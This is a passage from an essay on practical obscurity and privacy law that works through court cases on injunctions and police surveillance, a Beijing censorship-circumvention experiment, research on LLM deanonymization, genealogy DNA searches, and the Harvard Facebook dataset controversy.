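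Lady Hale also considered the interests of the couple's two young children. The Court of Appeal had thought it inevitable that they would eventually find out. She saw a great difference between learning it in the middle of a media storm and learning it from their parents, at an age and in a way the parents chose. She admitted that the court had no evidence yet about how much harm the children would suffer.

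The timing of the leaks also mattered. In 2008 Mr Justice Eady had refused to ban intimate footage of Max Mosley, then head of world motor sport's governing body, because several hundred thousand people had watched it before he asked for an order. In the footballer's case, the same judge kept an injunction in place because the leaks came after he had granted it, and he was unwilling to abandon a protection merely because many people had tried to defeat it. This makes sense, because if a leak were enough to end an injunction, everybody bound by one would have a reason to arrange a leak. But this reason for keeping an order applies even if the order no longer protects anyone.

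Eady also observed that if the coverage had reached saturation point, the newspaper would no longer have wanted to print the story. Justice Stevens had drawn the same kind of inference from the journalists' request for Medico's rap sheet. The inference is a useful check on anyone who demands access while insisting that access changes nothing. But it shows only that the restricted version is more useful to the person asking than what is already public, and the reason may be innocent.

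#### Lord Toulson's dissent

Lord Toulson accepted that information can remain secret despite some leakage, but he thought this story had leaked so widely that the idea of its remaining secret was "illusory", because anybody who seriously wanted the name could get it. The Act required the court to consider how available the information was. He saw no reason to treat print differently from the internet, and described the world of public information as "interactive and indivisible".

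Toulson also addressed intrusion. Republishing an intimate photograph is a fresh intrusion each time, because every viewer sees the person exposed. Here the newspaper wanted to publish facts, and he thought the law should treat facts differently once they are widely known. He expected the coverage to be acutely unpleasant but doubted that this would last longer than the unpleasantness already under way. He thought the parents could shield their children from the immediate publicity. The man could still sue for damages, and Toulson would not rule out punitive damages for a flagrant breach. He also worried that the public would lose respect for courts that seemed out of touch with reality.

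Toulson and the majority largely had different people in mind. Toulson asked whether people who wanted the name could find it, and they could. The majority was more concerned with people who weren't looking for it, such as a shopper passing a rack of newspapers or an acquaintance searching for the man's latest show. An injunction may keep the story from most of these people even if it does nothing to stop those who go looking. Toulson is probably right that it could do little about the man's friends and colleagues. Their opinion may have mattered most to him, and according to the Court of Appeal, they already knew.

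Nobody found out whose prediction was better. The parties settled in November 2016, and News Group agreed to pay an undisclosed sum.

### The Beijing experiment

There is unusually good evidence from China on how many people look for something just because they can. The government blocks many foreign websites, but people can get around the block with cheap software. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave this software to university students in Beijing and observed how they used it.

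The article's draft, Chen and Yang (2018), describes the design. The researchers recruited about 1,800 students. They set aside 331 who already used such software and randomly assigned the rest to four groups:

| Group | Students | Free software | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
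| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The students got premium software, worth $25 a month, free for 18 months. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran by itself on phones and computers, so they faced almost no cost or inconvenience in using it. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students visited, and told them that the service logged their activity.

Nearly half of the students who got only the software for bypassing censorship never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, puts the share who used it to read foreign news at under 5%.

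The encouragement was modest and lasted four months. Students first received four newsletters that introduced foreign news sites and explained how their coverage differed from that of the domestic press. They then got four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer they could find in a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. The encouraged students were 25% more likely to activate the software than students who had only the software. Their average time reading that edition rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. SCCEI compares this with 12.9 minutes for American subscribers on the paper's own site.

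The payments that encouraged students to read foreign news ended in March 2016, but the students were still reading it when the study finished in April 2017. By then about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying to keep their access. The students knew more about censored events, trusted the Chinese government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. Some of their knowledge spread to roommates. A student whose roommate had read about a sensitive event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question on it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this spread was too small to inform the whole student population, given how few students had access to begin with.

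The evidence suggests that fear doesn't explain the low take-up. Most of the participants, 77% of the men and 62% of the women, used the software at least once to look at pornography, though they knew their use was logged. And a few dollars would hardly have persuaded frightened students to read banned news. Chen and Yang concluded that students had underestimated what uncensored news was worth to them. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had thought of censorship as a matter of supply, and said, "We need to tell people where to look."

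These results are evidence against the assumption that everybody uses whatever is open to them. The open resource was free, fast and better than the censored one, yet s was close to zero for foreign news. The results also complicate the case for friction. When the researchers removed the friction, most students carried on as before, so the difficulty of getting through the block can't have been the only thing stopping them. The block may work mainly by keeping people from discovering what they are missing. The experiment couldn't test what would happen if the government lifted the block for everyone, because then students would also come across foreign news through friends and Chinese social media.

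The students also had no particular purpose, unlike most would-be misusers. Someone who plans to stalk a former partner already knows what he wants, so the pornography figures are probably a better guide to his behaviour than the news figures.

### Friction as a policy

The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that the Chinese government uses such half-measures deliberately. It uses fear sparingly, mostly against journalists and activists. For everyone else it relies on friction, such as slow connections, and on flooding, which means burying unwelcome news under other material. Citing her work, Chen and Yang report that the government concentrates on the gatekeepers of information and places few explicit prohibitions on ordinary users.

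The government apparently chose to leave the block incomplete. At the time of the experiment, software to get past it cost between nothing and $25 a month, and no law explicitly regulated its use. The government could have disrupted these services much more thoroughly than it did, and it sometimes shut down the cheaper ones, for example during the annual meeting of the national legislature. Chen and Yang presume that it held back because businesses needed a global connection. Only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought the software. Very few people got past the block even though anyone could do so for a few dollars, which counts against the argument that such a restriction is pointless.

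Friction can also backfire. In September 2014 the government suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people in China were already using. William Hobbs and Roberts found that the block led users to look for software to get around it, and that many of them then visited other blocked sites for the first time. Similarly, students in the Beijing experiment who noticed in April 2016 that the government had blocked *The Economist* spent significantly more time reading it.

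So friction seems to work best on things people have not yet learned to want, and worst on things they use every day. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to withdraw a popular resource after release. Roberts was studying repression, but her finding that small obstacles can change what millions of people know can be accepted equally by someone who dislikes the Chinese government's aims and someone who wants to protect a crime victim's address.

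### Determined users and cheaper searching

The usual reply is that friction deters casual users but not determined ones, who do most of the damage. The seriousness of this problem depends on the kind of harm, as another invented example illustrates.

Suppose 1,000 people, 950 of them casual and 50 determined, would look at a piece of information if it were easy to find. Friction stops 90% of the casual group, or 855 people, and none of the determined group. If the harm is like embarrassment, where every additional person who knows does equal damage, friction prevents 85.5% of it. If the harm is like violence, where each casual viewer has a 0.1% chance of attacking someone and each determined viewer has a 10% chance, the expected number of attacks without friction is 0.95 + 5 = 5.95. Stopping the same 855 people prevents 0.855 of those attacks, or about 14%.

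Practical obscurity protects privacy better than it protects security. A rap sheet or a sex scandal hurts someone largely in proportion to how many people see it. With a weapon design, almost all of the risk may come from a handful of readers, so the risk may remain high even if most people never look.

A newer reply is that the friction is disappearing. Search engines removed the need for most of the travelling that once protected Medico, and AI systems can now do much of the work of assembling scattered records. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models real Reddit users' comments and asked them to infer details the users had not stated outright, such as where they lived or what they earned. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% right on its first guess, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The Supreme Court also considered a fall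 in cost in *Carpenter v. United States*, which concerned police tracking of phones.

That model is now several generations old. Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues went further in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), using newer models to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. In their best result, the models found 68% of the true matches, with nine out of ten claimed matches correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. The researchers could check the answers only for people whose accounts they could already link, and these people may have been less careful than someone with a strong reason to hide. Even so, the results suggest that a pseudonym protects someone with a few years of ordinary posts much less than it used to.

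Easier searching doesn't defeat every restriction of this kind. If people come to rely on a few AI services to find things, a court could order those services to leave a name out, much as Lord Neuberger expected search engines to do. Such an order would affect most people who are merely curious, though not someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

An AI system with web access can supply the background knowledge and persistence that ordinary readers lacked in the Manchester case. The result of the ICO's test can therefore change over time. Information that was accessible only in theory in 2001 may be realistically accessible now, even though nobody has republished it. An authority that wants such information to stay obscure may have to take the record down, as the General Medical Council did after ten years.

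## Rules that bind the police but not the public

Making a resource harder to access does little to stop someone with training, money and time. Police officers on a serious case have all three, so the rules that keep them out of open resources either forbid the use outright or require a judge's permission. People object to such rules because they think an officer should be free to look at whatever any citizen may look at.

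The objection to these rules has moral force. A murdered woman's sister can upload her own DNA to a genealogy website to trace cousins, but the rules may bar the detective whose job is to find the killer from using the same site. It is hard to see whose privacy this protects when everyone else can still search.

### What anyone flying overhead could see

American judges have often accepted the parity argument. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant to search. But looking at something counts as a search only if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If it doesn't, the police may look without giving anyone a reason.

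In September 1982, police in Santa Clara, California, received an anonymous tip that a man named Ciraolo was growing marijuana behind his house. Two fences, one of them 10 feet high, blocked the view from the ground, so two officers trained to recognise marijuana flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet. They saw the plants, obtained a warrant and seized 73 of them. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the flight was not a search. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that any member of the public who flew over and "glanced down" could have seen everything the officers saw. A lower court had thought it important that the officers went up specifically to inspect this garden, but Burger found it hard to understand how a man's expectation of privacy could differ between two planes at the same height because they were flown for different purposes.

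This is the same-resource form of the pointlessness argument, applied to the view from the sky. The argument is right that a warrant requirement would not have hidden the garden from airline passengers. It is weaker on whether passengers would have done what the officers did, since a passenger might have noticed a green patch but would not have chartered a plane to check on it. Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the decision rested on one obvious fact, that the airspace is open to everyone, and that the majority never explained why this fact should deprive people of privacy in a fenced garden.

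In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court justices divided over whether a vantage point counts as public because people may legally use it or because they often do. A Florida officer had circled twice in a helicopter, 400 feet above a greenhouse with two missing roof panels, and seen marijuana through the gaps. Four justices thought the legal right of any member of the public to fly there was enough. Justice O'Connor, whose vote decided the case, disagreed with their reasoning. Because aviation rules exist to prevent crashes, she thought the test should be whether people actually fly at that height often enough to make an expectation of privacy unreasonable. Justice Brennan, dissenting with two others, wrote that on the four justices' theory a person loses all protection if "a single member of the public could conceivably position herself" to see in. Justice Blackmun dissented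 separately and also thought the frequency of flights mattered.

So five of the nine justices rejected the idea that legal public access is enough to let the police look. Riley lost anyway, because O'Connor put the burden of proof on him and he had offered no evidence that such flights were rare. Brennan also explained when it makes sense to treat the police like the public. Police may look at what lies in plain view because people lose very little privacy when an officer sees what every passer-by readily sees, but that reason doesn't apply where hardly anyone passes by.

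Whether the police may observe what the public can also depends on which tools people own. Federal agents pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house from the street to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The U.S. Supreme Court (2001) ruled five to four that this was a search. Under the Court's rule, as quoted in the Federalist Society's summary of the case, the government presumptively needs a warrant to use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could once have learned only by going in.

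Under that test, people have less protection from police use of a device as more of the public buys it. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars, and homeowners buy them to find draughts. If enough people own one, a prosecutor can argue that the device is in general public use and that officers need no warrant to point it at a bedroom wall, even though the person inside never agreed to this. In his dissent, Justice Stevens called the criterion somewhat perverse because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment spreads.

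People who own these cameras mostly point them at their own windows. Sales figures measure how many people could look into a stranger's house, but O'Connor's question about the helicopters was how many people actually do. This weakens one possible defence of the test, that there is no point in protecting people from the police when all their neighbours can see through the wall.

### What an officer can do that a neighbour cannot

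People who defend special rules for the police usually point to what officers can do with what they see. A neighbour who sees marijuana over the fence can gossip about it or report it, but an officer can get a warrant, force the door, arrest the owner and give evidence that sends him to prison. Limits on the police have a purpose even if nothing is secret, because they govern when the state may use those powers against somebody. Premise 1 of the pointlessness argument is therefore false for these rules.

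In 1948 the US Supreme Court described the Fourth Amendment as a means "to place obstacles in the way of a too permeating police surveillance". If a rule is meant to obstruct surveillance, making officers do more work is part of its purpose.

Such rules are also more likely to be obeyed than most bans, because police officers mostly follow rules and their cases can collapse if a judge excludes the evidence. The objection that a ban binds only the law-abiding therefore has less force here than against bans aimed at criminals. Officers also cannot avoid the rules by asking a citizen to search for them, because American courts treat a search by a private person acting as an agent of the government as a government search. An unprompted tip from a hobbyist remains lawful.

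A good reply is that the powers to arrest and to enter a home already have their own safeguards. The officers in *Ciraolo*, for example, obtained a warrant before they touched any plants. If a judge already controls the dangerous step, restricting what the police may look at seems unnecessary.

The Court was persuaded by an argument about scale. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores had made phone companies hand over Timothy Carpenter's location records without a warrant. Anyone on the street could have watched most of his journeys, and in a 1983 case about a radio beeper in a car, the Court had found no search because the driver's movements were exposed in that way. In *Carpenter* it held that a person can reasonably expect privacy in the whole of his movements, even though many of them took place in public. Following someone for a long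 time used to be so difficult and expensive that the police rarely did it, and people had relied on that (a form of practical obscurity). Phone records let an officer reconstruct anybody's past week with little effort.

### Two hours of Google's records

The U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. A man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to list the phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Macdonald (2026) notes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that such warrants reverse the logic of most investigations, because officers start with a place and a time and work back to a person.

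Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users. The officers chose nine of them and received data on two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. Then they chose three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who was eventually sentenced to more than 11 years, according to *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026).

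Six justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. The records came from Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. The government argued that two hours of these records reveal little about anyone. Justice Kagan answered for the majority that two hours is enough to show who went to a psychiatrist, a gun show or a political rally. She added that the police had picked their two hours with hindsight from a record of everything, which was convenient for them but, in her view, did not limit their power.

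The government's other argument, which resembles premise 2, was that Chatrie had already shared his movements with a company by switching on Location History. In the 1970s the Court had held that people lose protection for records they voluntarily give to a bank or a phone company. Kagan refused to extend that rule. Google had repeatedly prompted people to enable the service without saying in the prompt how often it would record them. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone also sends private material to some company's servers, so a rule that sharing ends privacy would leave almost nothing protected.

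Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but sharply questioned its reasoning. He asked why tracking a man electronically for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer could have followed him for just as long without a warrant. He would have decided the case on the ground that the records were Chatrie's own property.

Kagan's reasoning does supply an answer, though it concerns the database more than Chatrie. An officer who tails someone must choose that person beforehand and spend an afternoon on it. More than 500 million people had enabled Location History, so the police could choose any of them after the event with almost no effort. The growth in requests supports her. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Jacobs's *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant* quotes Jason Hong, a computer scientist, who expects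 the police to use a method all the time once its cost falls by orders of magnitude.

The ruling may not help Chatrie himself. The police had a warrant, and the Court left it to a lower court to decide whether that warrant was specific enough. Justice Jackson thought it plainly was not, at least for the later steps. She pointed out that the officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie would lose anyway because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. He also called the procedure obsolete. In July 2025, almost a year before the ruling, Google had moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it now says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

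None of these location records was public, so *Chatrie* doesn't refute the claim that officers may read what is on the open web. It does count against a common inference in the parity argument, that the police may have the complete record because passers-by could have seen each event. A network of street cameras would test the two lines of cases against each other, since every camera films only what a pedestrian could see. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, told reporters that the decision "plants the seeds" for arguments that other mass surveillance needs a warrant too. The police could reply, citing *Ciraolo*, that they don't need a warrant to observe what any member of the public could see.

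### GEDmatch

Genealogy databases fit the parity argument much better, because the public can use them. GEDmatch is a free website where people upload the results of consumer DNA tests to find relatives. In 2018 it held about a million profiles.

In April of that year, police in California arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer, for the murders and rapes committed by the Golden State Killer in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had converted DNA from an old crime scene into the kind of file a hobbyist would have and uploaded it to GEDmatch under an assumed name, posing as an ordinary user. The site matched it to distant cousins. The investigators and a genealogist then built family trees down from the shared ancestors until they found a man whose age and whereabouts fit the crimes. They confirmed his identity by testing DNA from his car door and his rubbish. DeAngelo pleaded guilty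 in 2020.

This case is among the best examples for the parity side. The investigators did not break into the database, and they used the same search page as everyone else to catch a man who had evaded capture for four decades. The important difference is that hobbyists normally upload their own DNA, or that of a relative who has agreed, while the investigators uploaded a stranger's to accuse him. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that they had also searched MyHeritage, a commercial database, without telling the company what they were doing.

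#### People who never joined

DeAngelo had not put his DNA on any of these sites, but his cousins had uploaded theirs, and he could not have stopped them. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Yaniv Erlich, Tal Shor, Itsik Pe'er and Shai Carmi used the profiles of 1.28 million people in the MyHeritage database to estimate that about 60% of searches for an American of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. They also calculated that a database covering only 2% of a population could provide such a match for nearly everyone in that population.

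A match to a third cousin might leave some 850 candidates. But the police usually know something else about the offender. Erlich and his co-authors showed that knowing the person's rough location, approximate age and sex would typically cut the list to 16 or 17 people.

A small calculation shows why so few members expose so many others. Suppose a share q of the population is in the database, and a person has k living relatives close enough for the site to recognise. If relatives join independently of one another, the chance that at least one has joined is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Take invented values of 0.5% for q and 200 for k. The chance is then about 63%, although 199 people in every 200 have stayed out. If one cousin decides never to join, it falls by only about 0.2 percentage points. If 86% of the members withdraw from police searches, it falls to 13%. (Real families don't join independently,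 since an interest in genealogy tends to run in them.)

Mass refusal to consent protects nearly everyone, but one person's refusal protects almost nobody, including that person. This is a reason to set the rule for the whole database and to doubt that a member can consent on behalf of the cousins their permission exposes.

#### From open access to opt-in

After DeAngelo's arrest, GEDmatch told its members that the police could use the site to investigate murders and sexual assaults. In November 2018 somebody broke into a church in Centerville, Utah, and choked a 71-year-old woman who was practising the organ. The attack was neither a murder nor a sexual assault, but Curtis Rogers, one of the site's founders, made an exception. The search led to a 17-year-old boy.

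BuzzFeed News reported the exception in May 2019, and many genealogists were angry that GEDmatch had broken its promise. Within days the site removed every profile from police searches unless its owner opted in. It also widened the list of crimes to include robbery and aggravated assault. That November the *New York Times* reported that about 185,000 of 1.3 million members had opted in, or 14%.

The change plainly affected the police, who lost access to all million profiles overnight and regained only a fraction of them, while ordinary members carried on searching as before. Genealogists who worked with the police complained that cases had stalled, which is a serious drawback because the cases were mostly rapes and murders.

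#### Broader warrants

A more practical objection is that officers who lose open access will seek warrants for broader searches. In July 2019 a judge in Florida approved a warrant that let an Orlando detective, Michael Fields, search all of GEDmatch, including the members who had just declined to take part. The site complied within a day. Ancestry and 23andMe have far larger databases and do not voluntarily let the police search them, so routinely granting such warrants could expose many more people than GEDmatch ever did. On this view, a hobbyist site that welcomes the police makes them less likely to seek those warrants.

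People who want judges involved could answer that the Florida warrant is how the system should work, because a detective had to name a crime and persuade someone outside the police. But the warrant authorised a search of more than a million people, almost none of whom had any connection to the crime. Chatrie's lawyers object to geofence warrants for the same reason, and the U.S. Supreme Court sent that question back without answering it. The safety-valve argument will be much weaker if lower courts decide that a warrant cannot cover everyone in a database. If they readily approve such warrants, opting out will give people little protection.

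#### Written rules and how well they held

In November 2019, the US Justice Department adopted an interim policy on genealogy searches for its own agencies and for investigations that it funds. The policy generally allows these searches only for murders, sexual offences and unidentified remains, and only after the official criminal DNA database has failed to produce a match. Investigators must identify themselves to the website, so they can no longer pose as an ordinary user, as officers did in 2018. They may use only sites that tell their members about police searches, and they may not arrest anyone based on a genealogical match alone.

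Maryland went further in 2021 with the first state law to require a judge's approval for these searches. The law allows them only for the most serious crimes and only on sites that notify their members and obtain their consent. It also sets penalties for violations, which a department's internal policy usually lacks.

Compliance with these rules has been imperfect. In August 2023 *The Intercept* reported that genealogists working on police cases had used a loophole in a GEDmatch comparison tool to see profiles whose owners had opted out. Those owners had followed the site's instructions and had no way to know that opting out hadn't worked.

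A prominent murder case then showed that a suspect gains little from a breach of these rules. After the killing of four University of Idaho students in November 2022, investigators traced DNA on a knife sheath to Bryan Kohberger. The defence objected that the FBI had searched MyHeritage, whose terms forbid police use. In February 2025 the judge refused to exclude the evidence, finding that Kohberger had no reasonable expectation of privacy in DNA left at a crime scene. He pleaded guilty that July.

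*Chatrie* probably wouldn't have helped him. Kagan relied on the idea that people regard their location history as their own, like a diary, but when police find a suspect through a cousin, the profile they searched belongs to the cousin. Alito noted in his dissent that a defendant cannot have evidence excluded by asserting other people's rights. The cousin is seldom on trial and may never learn of the search. So the Fourth Amendment gives little protection to the people whom genealogy searches expose most widely, and any further protection will have to come from laws like Maryland's.

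### Data that anyone may buy

Companies called data brokers sell data on people's movements, purchases and browsing, much of it gathered from phone apps. American government agencies are among their customers. The agencies again argue from parity that it seems absurd to stop the FBI from buying data that an advertiser or a foreign intelligence service may buy.

In a report that the government released in June 2023, a panel of advisers to the US intelligence community found that commercially available data now cover nearly everyone and include sensitive details that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person. Yet the agencies' rules largely treated anything for sale as publicly available and therefore less sensitive, which the advisers thought no longer made sense. They did not recommend that agencies stop buying the data, since the data are valuable for intelligence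 and rivals can buy them too.

"Anyone may buy it" also overstates how available the data is in practice. Few private people have the money or the wish to buy records of a whole city's movements, and advertisers who buy them do so to sell products. Almost anyone may legally buy such records, just as almost anyone could legally fly a helicopter over Riley's greenhouse, but few people do either.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. *Chatrie* has since given the bill's supporters a new argument. Kagan wrote that ordinary phone use does not amount to sharing information that companies can pass freely to the government, and a sale is one way of passing it on. But an agency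 can still argue that the ruling covers only data it demands, since Google was obeying a warrant while a broker sells willingly.

### AI models with limits on police use

Some AI companies sell a model to the public but restrict what the police may do with it. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that White House officials were annoyed with Anthropic, whose usage policy bars domestic surveillance. Anyone with a credit card could use the company's Claude models, but it had turned down contractors who wanted to use them in work for federal law enforcement agencies.

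The policy forbids anyone, including private customers, from using Claude to track people, so it is less of a double standard than it looks. In practice it still mainly affects the police, since few other customers conduct surveillance as a lawful part of their job.

The dispute grew in February 2026, when the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. His argument applies the Court's point in *Carpenter* to data that are lawfully for sale. The Trump administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and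 Anthropic sued in March.

A supplier's refusal, unlike Maryland's law, leaves the agency free to use another supplier. Within hours of the administration's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department, which it said contained similar limits. An agency that wanted no limits could run an open-weight model on its own computers. One company's policy may therefore do little to reduce surveillance, whereas a warrant requirement would bind the agency whichever model it used.

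## Rules that bind researchers but not the public

A sociologist may need an ethics board's approval to study web pages that advertisers and journalists read without permission. The best argument for restraining the police is that they act with the power of the state, but that argument does not apply to university researchers, who cannot arrest anyone. Critics of the approval requirement think it protects nobody, since the researcher sees only what everyone else can see.

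### The Facebook dataset

In September 2008 a team from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, released "Tastes, Ties, and Time", a dataset of about 1,700 Facebook profiles. The profiles came from nearly the whole first-year class of what the team called an anonymous university in the north-eastern United States, and nobody had asked the students for permission. Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, describes how quickly the anonymity failed.

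Facebook, the college and Harvard's ethics board had all agreed to the project. The team removed the students' names and planned to hold back their favourite books, films and music until 2011, because a list of tastes can be distinctive enough to identify someone. Other researchers had to apply for the data and sign a promise not to identify anyone. But anybody could download the codebook, which listed the variables and how many students fell into each category.

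Zimmer, an information scholar, identified the college using only the codebook and the team's public remarks. These sources indicated a private, co-educational college in New England with 1,640 students in the class of 2009, and he found seven candidates in a college database. The codebook's list of majors included Near Eastern Languages and Civilizations and Organismic and Evolutionary Biology, and only Harvard offered that mix. He named Harvard College eight days after the release. Within another week the team had stopped approving requests for the data, and the dataset was still offline in May 2010.

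Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab write in *Beyond the Belmont Principles* that outsiders identified some of the students too, but Zimmer says in his own account that nobody had positively identified a student and that he did not try to.

Jason Kaufman, who led the project, defended it in comments on Zimmer's blog with the equivalence form of the pointlessness argument. "Our dataset contains almost no information that isn't on Facebook," he wrote, and he asked whether a hacker couldn't get the same information just as easily from Facebook.

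Zimmer's most damaging reply was that the research assistants had access to profiles hidden from the public. Facebook let students restrict their profiles to people at their own college, and the assistants belonged to the college's network, so restricted profiles could still end up in the dataset. The team conceded in its codebook that it had classed each profile as public or private according to what the assistant who downloaded it could see. Zimmer could have added that the team made its first download in March 2006, six months before Facebook opened to the general public, when most people could not have seen any of the profiles.

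The exceptions implied by Kaufman's "almost" were also substantial. The college had given the team each student's official housing records so that the researchers could compare online friendships with who lived near whom. The college had collected these records to run its dormitories, and they were never on Facebook. It also supplied names and email addresses to help the assistants find all the students.

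Some students were still easy to recognise after their names were removed. The dataset had only one student each from Delaware, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana and Wyoming, and one who identified as Nepali. If a local newspaper had reported that a girl from Wyoming was going to Harvard, someone with the data could have found her entry and read her political views and sexual interests.

Kaufman also compared the project to sitting in a public square and taking notes on passers-by. Zimmer answered that an observer in a square sees whoever comes along, cannot watch everybody and has to guess their ages and backgrounds. The team had a full list of names and went back to the same students every year for four years.

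These replies show that Kaufman was wrong about some of the data, but Zimmer couldn't say how many students had restricted their profiles. Zimmer also writes that the dataset was released to the general public, although by his own account the team vetted applicants. The profiles were therefore under a form of controlled access. The problem came from the codebook, which the team had left open.

Zimmer also argues that taking people's information out of the setting they meant it for, and amassing it for strangers to study, is an affront to their dignity even if nobody suffers a tangible harm. Kaufman had seemed to assume that privacy matters only when somebody suffers such a harm, since he asked what a hacker would want with the information. Zimmer's argument would apply even if every profile had been open to everyone. To assess it, we need some account of which uses a setting allows.

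### Contextual integrity

Zimmer relied on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum for such an account. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1998) tried to answer an objection so persistent that she called it the "knock-down" argument. According to this argument, if you walk through town in a red sweater, you cannot expect other people to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it. By the same reasoning, anyone may record and pass on whatever people leave in view, and stopping them would violate their freedom. This goes further than the claim that restrictions are pointless, because it implies that a restriction is wrong even if it would achieve something.

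Nissenbaum's main example was a CD-ROM, announced in 1990 by the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax, that would have listed the names, estimated incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. About 30,000 people wrote to protest, and the companies cancelled it. Executives still insisted that the product would not have violated anyone's privacy, because it contained only information from the public domain. Nissenbaum treated the anger as evidence, but not proof, that something was wrong, and looked for what might justify the anger.

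Nissenbaum proposed that every social setting has norms about which information may go to whom. Contextual integrity holds when people respect those norms and fails when they don't, whether or not the information is secret or intimate. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives the example of patients who accept that their doctor may discuss their records with a specialist, but who would be shocked if the doctor sold those records to a marketing company.

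She also saw that the norms must protect something valuable, because if they were only habits, companies could break them until everyone got used to it. One candidate, which she takes from the philosopher James Rachels, is that people need some control over who knows what about them to have different kinds of relationships with friends, employers and parents.

In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider turn the theory into a five-step procedure. An analyst identifies the setting, describes the flow of information, identifies the norms that govern it and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis stops. If it breaks a norm, or if no norm covers it, the analyst takes the fifth step and evaluates the practice.

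For the Harvard data, the setting is social life among students at one college. The flow has five parts, and most of them changed when the team built its dataset:

| Part of the flow | On Facebook | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | A student | The same student, without a name |
| Sender | The student | The research team |
| Recipient | Friends, or others at the college | Approved researchers anywhere |
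| Type of information | Tastes, friends, views, background | The same, plus housing records |
| Condition | The student chooses what to post and can take it down | The team copies it without asking and keeps it |

In the third and fourth steps, using the housing records for research clearly breaks a norm, since students give a college their details so that it can house them. Using a profile that a student had restricted to the college also breaks one. The norm for a profile open to everyone is harder to identify. In 2006 there was probably no settled expectation about sociologists using such profiles, so the procedure calls for an evaluation in that case too.

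The evaluation considers the effects on everyone involved, wider moral principles and the purposes of the setting. Sociologists gained data on a nearly complete social network over several years, which surveys can hardly provide. The students had no say and couldn't correct mistakes. If they had expected strangers to keep their profiles permanently, they might have posted less, making the network less useful for getting to know one another. Nobody has shown that this happened. On balance, this seems to support a more limited project, with the students' consent or at least without the housing records and restricted profiles, rather than a ban on studying Facebook.

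Somebody else could follow the same steps and reach a different conclusion. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, cites several critics who think contextual integrity gives no determinate answers. He adds that this would help companies in court. For a new technology, a judge would have to pick a familiar setting to compare it with and then weigh competing values. A company with good lawyers is better placed to argue about both than an aggrieved individual.

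Kaufman and Zimmer had a dispute of this kind. Kaufman compared Facebook to a public square, where anyone may watch, and Zimmer compared it to a closed community. The choice of comparison largely decides the outcome for an open profile. It makes no difference to the housing records, because nobody could see those by watching people in a public square.

### The exemption for public data

American regulations are closer to Kaufman's view. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, exempts research on publicly available information that somebody collected for another purpose, even if the people are identifiable. The exemption depends on where the researcher got the data, so it applies whether the researcher publishes averages or the profiles themselves. According to Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya's *Privacy in Public?*, ethics boards therefore rarely concern themselves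 with public data.

There is a good case for the exemption. Review takes time, and most studies of public posts report only totals and trends. Review is also unreliable. Harvard's board approved the Facebook project, so compulsory review alone would not have prevented the release.

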